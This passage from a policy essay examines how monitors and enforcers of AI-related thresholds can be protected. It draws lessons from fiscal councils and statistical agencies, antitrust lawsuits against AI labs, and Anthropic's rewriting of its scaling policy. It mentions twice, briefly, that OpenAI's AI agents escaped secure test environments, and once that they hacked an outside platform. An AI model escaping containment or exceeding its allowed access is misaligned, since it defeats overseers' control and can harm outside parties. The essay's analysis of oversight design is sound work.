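A postponed election is visible to everyone, but a monitor has to work out what share of frontier computing power a company holds, or whether a tax office could still run without AI. The monitor will sometimes have to publish a number that a government or a large company would like to suppress. Public finance has the most experience with this problem. Nearly every country has a statistical agency, and many have added a *fiscal council*, a permanent, nonpartisan body of experts that publicly assesses the government's budget plans.

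### Influence without power

*Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 fiscal councils in the International Monetary Fund's database at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010. About four in five assess the government's forecasts, and nearly as many check whether it obeys *fiscal rules* such as a limit on the deficit. About a third prepare forecasts of their own. The smallest councils have three employees and the largest more than 200, according to the database's manual, *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

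Few fiscal councils can change a budget, so their main tool is publicity. Suppose a tax cut before an election would gain a government 10 points of support, but lose it 15 if voters learned that hidden borrowing had paid for it. If voters have a 40 percent chance of finding out, the expected loss is 6 points and the government still benefits from the tax cut. If a council's public forecast raises that chance to 80 percent, the expected loss is 12 points and the government does better without the tax cut. The discussion paper *Fiscal Councils* develops this idea in a fuller model, where a council with no direct control over policy still reduces excessive borrowing because voters understand the budget better.

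This influence depends on a free press and real elections, so a monitor of electoral competition would have the least influence when it found that competition was weakest.

Some councils have more influence because the government has a *comply-or-explain* duty, which lets it reject the council's forecast but requires it to justify its own in public. Grenada, Spain and the United Kingdom have such duties. Grevesmühl's *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* describes how a 2024 EU directive extends the principle to councils' assessments. Member states had until the end of 2025 to write it into national law. The duty makes officials give an argument that others can check, even if the argument is poor. Alonso and colleagues note that councils with no other role in the budget may have little impact.

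A council can also help to start a response. In budget law, a trigger is called a *correction mechanism*, and it sets out what a government must do after breaking a fiscal rule. About 40 percent of countries with fiscal rules had one in 2024, up from 4 percent in 2000. In Slovakia, for example, when debt passes a first threshold, the finance minister must explain the rise to parliament. At higher thresholds, the government must freeze spending and then propose a balanced budget. Most EU governments agreed in a 2012 treaty, the Fiscal Compact, that independent bodies would monitor such mechanisms, including whether the conditions for starting them had been met. This makes it harder for a government to put off that decision in the way the Obama administration did over Egypt.

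Investors seem to take the clearer mechanisms seriously. Alonso and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra interest investors demand from a country falls by about 0.75 percentage points in the year after it adopts a rule with a correction fixed in advance.

### Do fiscal councils make a difference?

Governments tend to forecast healthier budgets than they deliver. In the EU, this optimism was smaller by about 0.7 percent of GDP in countries and years with a fiscal council. After controlling for lasting differences between countries and for shocks common to all of them, the average size of the forecast error was about 1.1 percent of GDP smaller with a council (standard error 0.6). Compliance with deficit and spending rules was better by a similar amount. Both estimates narrowly miss statistical significance at the 5 percent level, and compliance with debt rules showed no comparable improvement.

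In the same data, countries with stricter fiscal rules had *more* optimistic budget forecasts, perhaps because such forecasts let a government appear to comply. If a trigger's harsher response similarly gives people more reason to distort the measurement, the monitor needs more protection.

These comparisons cannot show that the councils caused the improvement. Governments that already manage their budgets carefully may be the ones that create councils. Benelli (2018), in *Instituições fiscais independentes*, also found that two years before countries adopted a council, their budget balance before interest payments was about 2.6 percent of GDP worse, relative to other countries. By the year before adoption, the gap was no longer significant. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore attribute to the council a recovery that had begun without it.

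Benelli dealt with this by using *synthetic control*, which compares each country that has a council with a weighted mix of countries that don't. The mix is chosen so that its budgets followed the same path as the country's before the council existed. Its later path is an estimate of what would have happened without the council. Benelli found no significant effect on budgets.

Marcano, Sánchez and Puente (2024), in *¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?*, used a similar method on 13 to 15 councils, depending on the outcome measured. All nine of their main estimates were in the hoped-for direction, but only one was statistically significant, an improvement of 1.9 percent of GDP in the balance before interest. One significant result in nine is weak evidence, because nine independent tests would produce at least one 37 percent of the time even if councils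 had no effect. These tests overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide.

It is also weak evidence of failure. The central estimate was that public debt fell by 4.2 percent of GDP, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 percent to a rise of about 11 percent. Kopits (2011), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, adds that a government may drop a bad plan because it expects criticism, and nobody can observe the plans it dropped.

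Councils probably make official forecasts somewhat less biased, but nobody has shown that they reliably change budgets. Between 2004 and 2024, countries with fiscal rules exceeded their deficit limits 47 percent of the time. This is less discouraging for a trigger than it sounds, because the monitor's job is to measure correctly, and the enforcer has to make sure the response follows.

### Protecting the monitor

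The European Commission's *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026) recommends that a council have its status in law, a proper nomination procedure, freedom to recruit, stable resources and access to information. Statistical agencies add some protections of their own. Each feature blocks a different way of silencing a monitor:

| Feature | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Closing the monitor or narrowing its task by ministerial order |
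| Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct | Dismissing its head over an unwelcome number |
| Budget set for several years | Cutting its money after a critical report |
| Legal right to data | Withholding the figures it needs |
| Published methods | Changing the calculation unnoticed, or accusing it of bias |
| Release dates set in advance | Holding back bad news until after an election |
| Foreign members | Threatening members' careers at home |

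Fiscal councils and statistical agencies are often vulnerable through their funding. Kopits reports that governments in Canada and Sweden cut or threatened to cut their councils' funds after critical assessments. An interruption in funding can also do unintended damage. The US government shut down for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress had not approved its funding, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics never produced an unemployment rate for October.

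Council members usually serve terms of four to nine years. Most councils allow reappointment, which gives members a reason to please whoever decides on it. Only about half can recruit foreigners. The IMF's database records what the law provides, and Alonso and colleagues admit that it is often hard to tell whether councils are independent in practice.

### Three monitors under attack

Hungary's first fiscal council had, on paper, almost every feature in the table. According to Kopits, who chaired it, parliament unanimously elected its three members to non-renewable nine-year terms. Public bodies had to hand over any data, even confidential data, within two weeks. The council had its own staff, who once checked some 300 proposed budget amendments in three days and found that most broke the rules. When a Socialist government tried to stop reporting the losses of state-owned companies, the council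 protested and the government backed down.

Viktor Orbán's government, which took office in 2010 with a two-thirds majority, passed the same change anyway. That November the council called the government's medium-term projections grossly optimistic. Parliament controlled the council's yearly budget, and by the end of the year it had removed the council's funding, abolished its staff and replaced its members. Orbán's allies also tried to oust the central bank governor, but failed because an EU treaty protected him. Kopits concludes that only a similar EU guarantee could have saved the council. He is not neutral, but the governor's case supports his conclusion.

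Hungary's Fiscal Council still exists, and it has gained power. Since 2012 the constitution has required its consent before parliament can pass a budget. Its three members are the head of the audit office, the head of the central bank and a chair appointed by the country's president. The latest chair received a six-year term in January 2024, long enough to outlast the government then in office. Long terms protect a monitor from the next government, even when the monitor is loyal to the previous one, and a monitor with a veto can itself become a form of entrenchment. It is safer to choose members by a procedure that the opposition can block, and to give the monitor no veto.

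In Greece, the government's critics attacked the chief statistician personally. Andreas Georgiou, formerly of the IMF, became head of the newly independent statistical agency in August 2010, after years of false deficit figures. In November he raised the estimated deficit for 2009 from 13.6 to 15.4 percent of GDP. European institutions accepted his figures, but Greek prosecutors accused him of inflating them. A court later gave him a two-year suspended sentence for publishing the revision without a board vote. The economist Xafa points out in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues* that the European statistical code gives the agency's head "sole responsibility" for publication.

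Georgiou also lost a civil case for "simple slander". The American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021) explains that this offence covers true statements that damage someone's reputation. Greece's supreme court annulled the ruling in 2023, Amstat News (2023) reports. The same year, the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair trial over the missing vote. The finding did not clear him, but the Greek courts agreed to reopen that case, with proceedings set for September 2025.

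His figures survived, but few people would want his job if it carried the same legal risks. A monitor's founding law should state who approves its figures, so that nobody can later prosecute officials over the procedure. It should also protect officials who publish in good faith from personal lawsuits and pay for their legal defence.

The American case was much quicker. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged. The Senate had confirmed her to a four-year term, but the term did not protect her because the law lets a president remove a commissioner early.

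The published methods and the release calendar held up better. Career staff calculate the jobs figures from a survey of employers and revise them as late answers arrive. The next report came out on the scheduled day with worse figures, showing 22,000 new jobs in August and a small loss in June. Trump's first choice as successor, E.J. Antoni, had suggested suspending the monthly report, but the White House withdrew his nomination. The dismissal may still have done harm that is hard to see, since later commissioners know that a bad report can get them fired, and people who believed the accusation have less reason to trust the next figure.

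### Who could monitor AI

Several bodies already watch AI developers, or soon will. None has all the protections in the table above.

| Monitor | Data it can compel | Who pays | Who controls its head's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None; developers give access voluntarily | British government | The technology ministry |
| EU AI Office | Documents and access to models, backed by fines | EU budget | European Commission |
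| UN scientific panel on AI | None | UN resources and voluntary contributions | Its members, who elect two co-chairs |
| *International AI Safety Report* | None | Mainly the British government | The British government, which chose the chair |
| Epoch AI | None | Donors and clients, including AI companies | Its own board |
| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | What the law and their contract let them see | Normally the developer | The audit firm, which the developer can replace |

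The bodies with the best access are the least independent. The AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, but it is a department of the Commission, which also negotiates with the governments and companies concerned. The Commission's release of funds to Hungary in 2023 is a reason not to rely on its judgement alone. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting a panel of independent scientists send the office a formal alert about a model, although the office decides how to respond.

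The British institute has tested many leading models before release, which takes technical skill that most fiscal councils could not match. But the government created it inside a ministry without a separate law, and could reorganise it without one. The institute also has to stay on good terms with developers, because they can stop cooperating.

The UN panel does well on terms of office and foreign membership. Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against the appointments, so the panel can hardly count on American help getting data.

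The *International AI Safety Report* has many contributors, which gives it unusual protection against government interference. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text, while more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the experts who advised them. Any government that tried to alter the findings would have to do so in front of all the others. But the report summarises existing research, usually once a year, and makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope than the first, which had a section on market concentration. The report is therefore useful for checking whether an indicator makes sense, but it comes out too rarely to supply quarterly readings.

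Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, comes closest to measuring frontier concentration. It estimates computing power from public evidence such as satellite images of data centres, building permits and chip sales, and it publishes its methods. But OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of mathematical ability, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced a record score on it. There is no sign that the payment changed any result, but a statistical agency could not have accepted such a payment.

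Illinois was the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Under such laws the company normally hires the auditor, who faces the same conflict every year because they would like to be hired again. The EU's Digital Services Act also makes large platforms pay for their audits, but it forbids fees that depend on the result and makes platforms change auditors after ten years. A stronger remedy would be for a regulator to choose the auditor and charge all developers a levy. Anyone setting up a new panel, such as the one that was to verify artificial general intelligence for OpenAI and Microsoft or the one that MacAskill proposes, would also need to settle who funds it and who can dismiss its members.

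None of these bodies checks whether a hospital or tax office could work without AI. National audit offices might be the best choice for this. Kopits counts them in more than 150 countries, and they already have the legal right to inspect public bodies. They could run fallback drills as a new kind of inspection, without the need for a new institution.

### A second monitor abroad

A government can dismiss its own statisticians, but it has no such power over those who work for another country. In 2007, Argentina's government began manipulating its inflation figures, and it later fined economists who published their own. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, announced an average of private estimates every month. The economist Alberto Cavallo, working in the United States, collected prices from Argentine supermarkets' websites. His index rose by about 20 percent a year,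 while the official one rose by about 8 percent. Anyone could find the real rate, but the official figures regained their credibility only after voters replaced the government in 2015.

If a trigger depends on several monitors, its designers have to decide in advance how to combine their figures, or each side will quote whichever figure suits it. The middle value is harder to manipulate than the average. Suppose the threshold is a 40 percent share of computing power and two honest monitors report 41 and 43 percent, while a third, under pressure, reports 30. The average is 38, which would not trigger the response. The middle value is 41, which would, and it would still be 41 if the third monitor reported zero. This works only while a majority of the monitors are honest and have separate sources.

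Duplicate monitors would help most with frontier concentration, because people abroad can see data centres and count chip exports. They could not see how much of its computing power a company was using on an unreleased model. They would be little use for fallback capacity, since no country is likely to let foreigners switch off its tax office's software for a day to test it. Foreign observers have monitored elections for decades, but they generally need an invitation from the government they will be assessing.

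## Who acts once a threshold is crossed

A monitor can publish an accurate figure on schedule and still change nothing, because someone else has to carry out the response. Enforcers have budgets and careers to protect, and they often have something to lose by angering the company or party they have to restrain.

### The enforcer's own calculation

Let $B$ be what the enforcer itself gains by acting, such as public credit, and $C$ what acting costs it in money and staff time. The target retaliates with probability $q$, and retaliation does the enforcer $D$ of damage. The enforcer will act only if

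$$B > C + qD.$$

This condition leaves out the public's gain. Breaking up a company might save the public billions, but the official who brings the case receives hardly any of that.

As a company grows, both $q$ and $D$ tend to rise. A small developer can only complain, while one that runs the tax office's software can threaten to withdraw it. Suppose that $D$ is 50 and that the other quantities change with the company's share of frontier computing power:

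| Company's share | Gain from acting | Cost | Expected retaliation | Result for the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 10 | 20% of 50 = 10 | +10 |
| 55% | 35 | 10 | 50% of 50 = 25 | 0 |
| 70% | 40 | 10 | 80% of 50 = 40 | −10 |

The enforcer's gain from acting rises as the danger becomes more obvious, but the retaliation it expects rises faster. The enforcer acts if the trigger fires at 40 percent but does nothing if it fires at 70 percent, when the public needs the response more. The threshold therefore has to be below 55 percent, even if a court case could still succeed at 70 percent.

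If the enforcer waits for better evidence at 40 percent, as it may be tempted to do, it would be keeping an option that it won't use later. A legal duty to act helps by penalizing inaction. At 70 percent, any penalty above 10 would be enough, provided somebody was still willing to impose it.

The numbers are illustrative, and the pattern need not hold. An official who needs votes may find an unpopular giant an attractive target, in which case $B$ grows faster than $qD$. Much depends on who pays the enforcer and who can dismiss it.

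### Comparing enforcers

| Enforcer | Independence | Speed | Competence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Low if the government relies on the target | Days | Depends on their civil servants | High, since voters can remove them |
| Independent agencies | Depends on who can dismiss their heads | Months to years | High | Moderate, through the law that created them |
| Courts | High while judges' jobs are secure | Weeks for a temporary order, years for a judgment | High on law, lower on AI | High, but they must wait for a case |
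| State attorneys general | High towards the president | Months to sue, years to win | Uneven | High at home, weaker for national questions |
| Private plaintiffs | High | Days to sue, years to win | Depends on their lawyers | Low, since nobody chose them |
| Foreign governments | High, but open to trade threats | Months to years | High in the EU, uneven elsewhere | Low among the people affected |
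| Company staff | Low, since the company pays them | Hours | Highest on the technology | Low outside the company |

The enforcers who can act fastest are mostly the least independent. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The staff could overrule the board almost at once, but they used that power to protect him. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, which suggests they did not expect to slow it from inside their companies.

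Foreign governments have less to fear from a company, but its home government may retaliate on its behalf. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, President Trump threatened trade measures the same day. The Commission had imposed the fine despite the risk of retaliation, but a small country might not have. Governments may also shield each other, as Hungary and Poland did when each promised to veto action against the other.

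Presidents cannot dismiss state attorneys general, and voters elect most of them. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing. But OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a secure test environment earlier that month, so the pause is weak evidence that the motion worked.

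Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, and the states shared lawyers. Many of the accusations also resembled claims that Meta had recently settled, so the lawyers were working with familiar claims. A case about frontier concentration would require new evidence and considerable economic analysis.

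### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

The United States has two federal antitrust enforcers, the Department of Justice and the FTC. Presidents have long been able to dismiss the head of the Department of Justice. But in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump dismissed both Democrats on the five-member commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause, the ABA Journal reports. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

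On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled the 1935 decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who wields it. It reasoned that the FTC uses this power when it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house or sues in federal court. In a separate case the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The three dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

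Both federal antitrust enforcers now answer to the president, who can remove FTC commissioners even if they have done nothing wrong. A company that wants to stop an FTC case therefore only needs to persuade the president. Suppose this raises the chance of retaliation at a 40 percent share from 20 to 60 percent. The enforcer's result would then fall from +10 to −10, and a threshold that used to be early enough would be too late.

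But legal protection from dismissal never guaranteed action. The FTC's members still had it when they stopped challenging mergers in moderately concentrated markets. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts's argument that officials whom the president can dismiss "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people". A president who wants the FTC to honour a threshold can now insist on it, but a trigger is also supposed to work under a president who doesn't want it honoured.

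Congress could still make a response harder to stop. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules and supermajority votes as options. As usually written, these rules would weaken a trigger by preventing a commission from acting. But Congress could write them so that a response takes effect unless four of the five commissioners vote to suspend it. No more than three commissioners may belong to one party, so the president's party could not suspend the response alone, even if the other seats were empty. A president could try to fill those seats with friendly independents, and nobody knows whether the Court would accept the four-vote requirement.

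A monitor that only measures would be easier to protect. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". This seems to cover an office that reports companies' computing power to Congress but cannot punish the companies.

Private monitors have less protection. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation of AI companies includes METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the news came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. There is no evidence that the FTC meant to punish METR, but a federal investigation is a heavy burden for a small organisation, and a monitor that fears one may publish more cautiously.

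### Two private lawsuits

Private plaintiffs can sue without an official's permission. In the autumn of 2026, two groups of them sued leading AI companies, one because it objected to a slowdown in AI development and the other because it wanted development to stop.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the exchange was an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

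The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they took their evidence from the companies' public statements. This is a weakness, because welcoming a rival's proposal is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. The plaintiffs may find more evidence in the safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had been going on for several weeks by mid-September, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

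On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an incident in July in which hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later. The nonprofits also quote the companies' warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

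California law lets private plaintiffs bring such a case only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement. Persuading a judge to halt an industry over mostly future harm will be much harder. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that such suits can succeed before a disaster.

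Successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses plus legal costs, while the nonprofits can win a court order but no damages. Under American law, $B$ is therefore larger for challenging a joint slowdown than for challenging a dangerous race.

A third suit came closer than either of these cases to addressing one company's power over the others. ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the rest of the dispute to private arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). A threshold written into law would make such cases simpler, because plaintiffs would only have to show that a company had crossed it.

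### Why companies can't simply agree on a trigger

A company that adopts a trigger alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, so companies have a reason to adopt one together. But a shared trigger is an agreement between competitors to hold back under certain conditions, and safety is a poor defence for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the engineers had defended by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

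Courts let competitors write safety standards together, so the legal risk depends on the response they agree on. A rule that nobody releases a certain kind of model without agreed safeguards resembles a standard, while a rule that everyone stops training at once looks more like a cartel limiting output. If the leading developers agreed that none of them would exceed 40 percent of frontier computing power, they would come close to dividing up the market, which American courts usually condemn whatever the motive. A trigger based on frontier concentration therefore has to come from legislation.

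In his essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

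Their suspicion is reasonable. Companies that agree on the pace of development can also protect their lead over everyone else, and a pact meant to preserve reversibility could reduce it. But fear of triple damages may discourage even harmless cooperation, such as comparing test results.

That kind of cooperation may not need an exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether such work fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from antitrust agencies. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S.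 Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Guidance would not have prevented the September suit, however, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Only Congress can reliably block such suits. A narrow law could protect the exchange of test results and safeguards while leaving regulators to handle any agreement on when to stop training.

### Getting around a reluctant enforcer

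Letting any of several enforcers start the response reduces the dependence on a single one. Suppose five enforcers decide independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of acting against a real danger and a 5 percent chance of acting against a harmless company. The chance that at least one acts against a real danger is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83 percent. But the chance that a harmless company has to defend itself rises from 5 percent to $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23 percent. Both effects shrink if the enforcers copy one another, as the eight states largely did. Some enforcers may also use their power against the safeguard, as the September plaintiffs are doing. So it is safer to let many enforcers start an inquiry but leave a break-up to a court.

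When a response takes effect without a new decision, the target has fewer people to punish. The waiting period for large mergers already works this way, and a legislature could also freeze a company's acquisitions on the day its share crossed the threshold. The reversed veto over Iran's sanctions likewise meant that supporters of the sanctions didn't have to win a vote. But a false alarm also triggers the response automatically, no official has to answer for it, and the company will put pressure on the monitor instead. A short freeze with a quick appeal would limit the damage from a false alarm.

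Designers can also place money or rights beyond the target's reach. An independent fund could pay the salaries and legal costs of officials who lost their jobs for enforcing a threshold. If this cut $D$ from 50 to 30, the enforcer's result at a 70 percent share would rise from −10 to +6, so it would act. A developer could deposit money with a foreign court and lose it if it ignored the trigger. A trustee could hold a working copy of the AI system a hospital depends on, which the hospital would have the right to use if the supplier withdrew the service.

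But whoever holds these assets gains power too. Trustees with copies of the leading AI models would attract thieves and spies, and could favour one side in a dispute without facing election. If nobody can remove the trustees, the safeguard is itself a form of lock-in. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that trustees may release a model only on a court's order. The judges would then have to be independent of the company and the government.

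## What AI companies did with their own triggers

A company that writes a trigger for itself usually also measures the indicator, carries out the response and can rewrite the rule. One would expect it to keep promises that are easy to fulfill and rewrite demanding ones before it has to act on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have made several such promises since 2018, and their record mostly fits this pattern.

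### Safeguards that Anthropic switched on

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required each level's safeguards to be in place when a model reached the corresponding capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

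On May 22, 2025, Anthropic activated the third level of safeguards because it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological weapon. The safeguards included tighter security and programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply, and that the burden on the company was reasonable. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January, believes its models would not have become so hard to misuse without the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

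Anthropic kept this promise, but it had narrowed it beforehand. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that on March 31, 2025, the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. On May 14, eight days before the activation, it decided that third-level security need not stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that misuse by many people was more likely to come from a trick that defeats the classifiers than from a stolen model. This is plausible, but a company has the strongest motive to find such reasons just before a deadline. The journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to the March change in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025). Anthropic's summary of the new version had omitted the change, although a marked-up copy of the policy showed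 it.

### Removing the promise to pause

The higher levels would have been much harder to reach. If AI began to speed up AI research dramatically, Anthropic would have needed to protect its models against theft by governments. The research organisation RAND considers the strongest such protection "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. The policy required Anthropic to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

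Version 3.0 removed that requirement on February 24, 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the American government had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but protection against theft by governments became a recommendation.

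The old promise always had an exception, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace through the versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. Under the third version, Anthropic provides the lower level of protection by default and goes higher only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

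### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' reply

Karnofsky led the rewriting. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not neutral, but his defence is unusually frank. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself in advance, and he calls the old design a mistake because detailed promises about a technology that changes this fast may require the wrong action. He also thinks that a lone pause would look alarmist and encourage rivals as long as the evidence of danger persuades few people outside the company.

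Karnofsky argues that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have done Anthropic great damage, with little benefit to the public. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below those thresholds, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a company loses 60 in reputation if outsiders discover that it has crossed a threshold without declaring it, and let $p$ be the probability that they do. If the required response costs $c$, declaring the crossing pays only when

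$$60p > c.$$

If the response is a report that costs 3, the company should declare as soon as $p$ exceeds 5 percent. If it is a pause that costs 50, the company can stay silent until $p$ exceeds 83 percent, and $p$ will rarely be that high when the tests are ambiguous. An expensive response therefore makes the company's own measurements less reliable, even if everyone tries to be honest.

The critics reply that a promise its author can rewrite at will is not a commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company's future decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes an exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that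 the policy stated the conditions, not that they would never change. Mowshowitz replies that some people relied on such assurances when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and that the company benefited.

The two sides disagree more about what Anthropic owes for the decision than about the decision itself. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic drop the policy openly than quietly break it just before a release. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but came to a similar view, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

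Karnofsky's argument about incentives is good, but it applies to every trigger that requires a burdensome response from whoever monitors it. Anthropic dealt with the problem by making the response less burdensome. It could also have let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the line. The current policy takes a small step toward this by requiring outside review of some risk reports, but the reviewers can only comment. The chief executive and another company officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust meant to protect Anthropic's public mission. The trust has no veto, and a change can take effect on the day the company publishes it. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

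### The threshold arrives

Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met its threshold for faster AI research, less than nine months after it removed the promise to pause. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, although it was uncertain.

The old policy would probably have required Anthropic to have much stronger security by then, pause, or invoke the escape clause. Nobody can be sure, because the company had reworded this threshold twice since February. In July it ruled that the threshold would count as crossed only if AI progress was speeding up overall, not if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. The timing is still the best evidence that Anthropic rewrote a trigger with demanding requirements shortly before it would have fired. Karnofsky has been open about this, since the company's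 leaders already thought they might cross the higher thresholds within two years.

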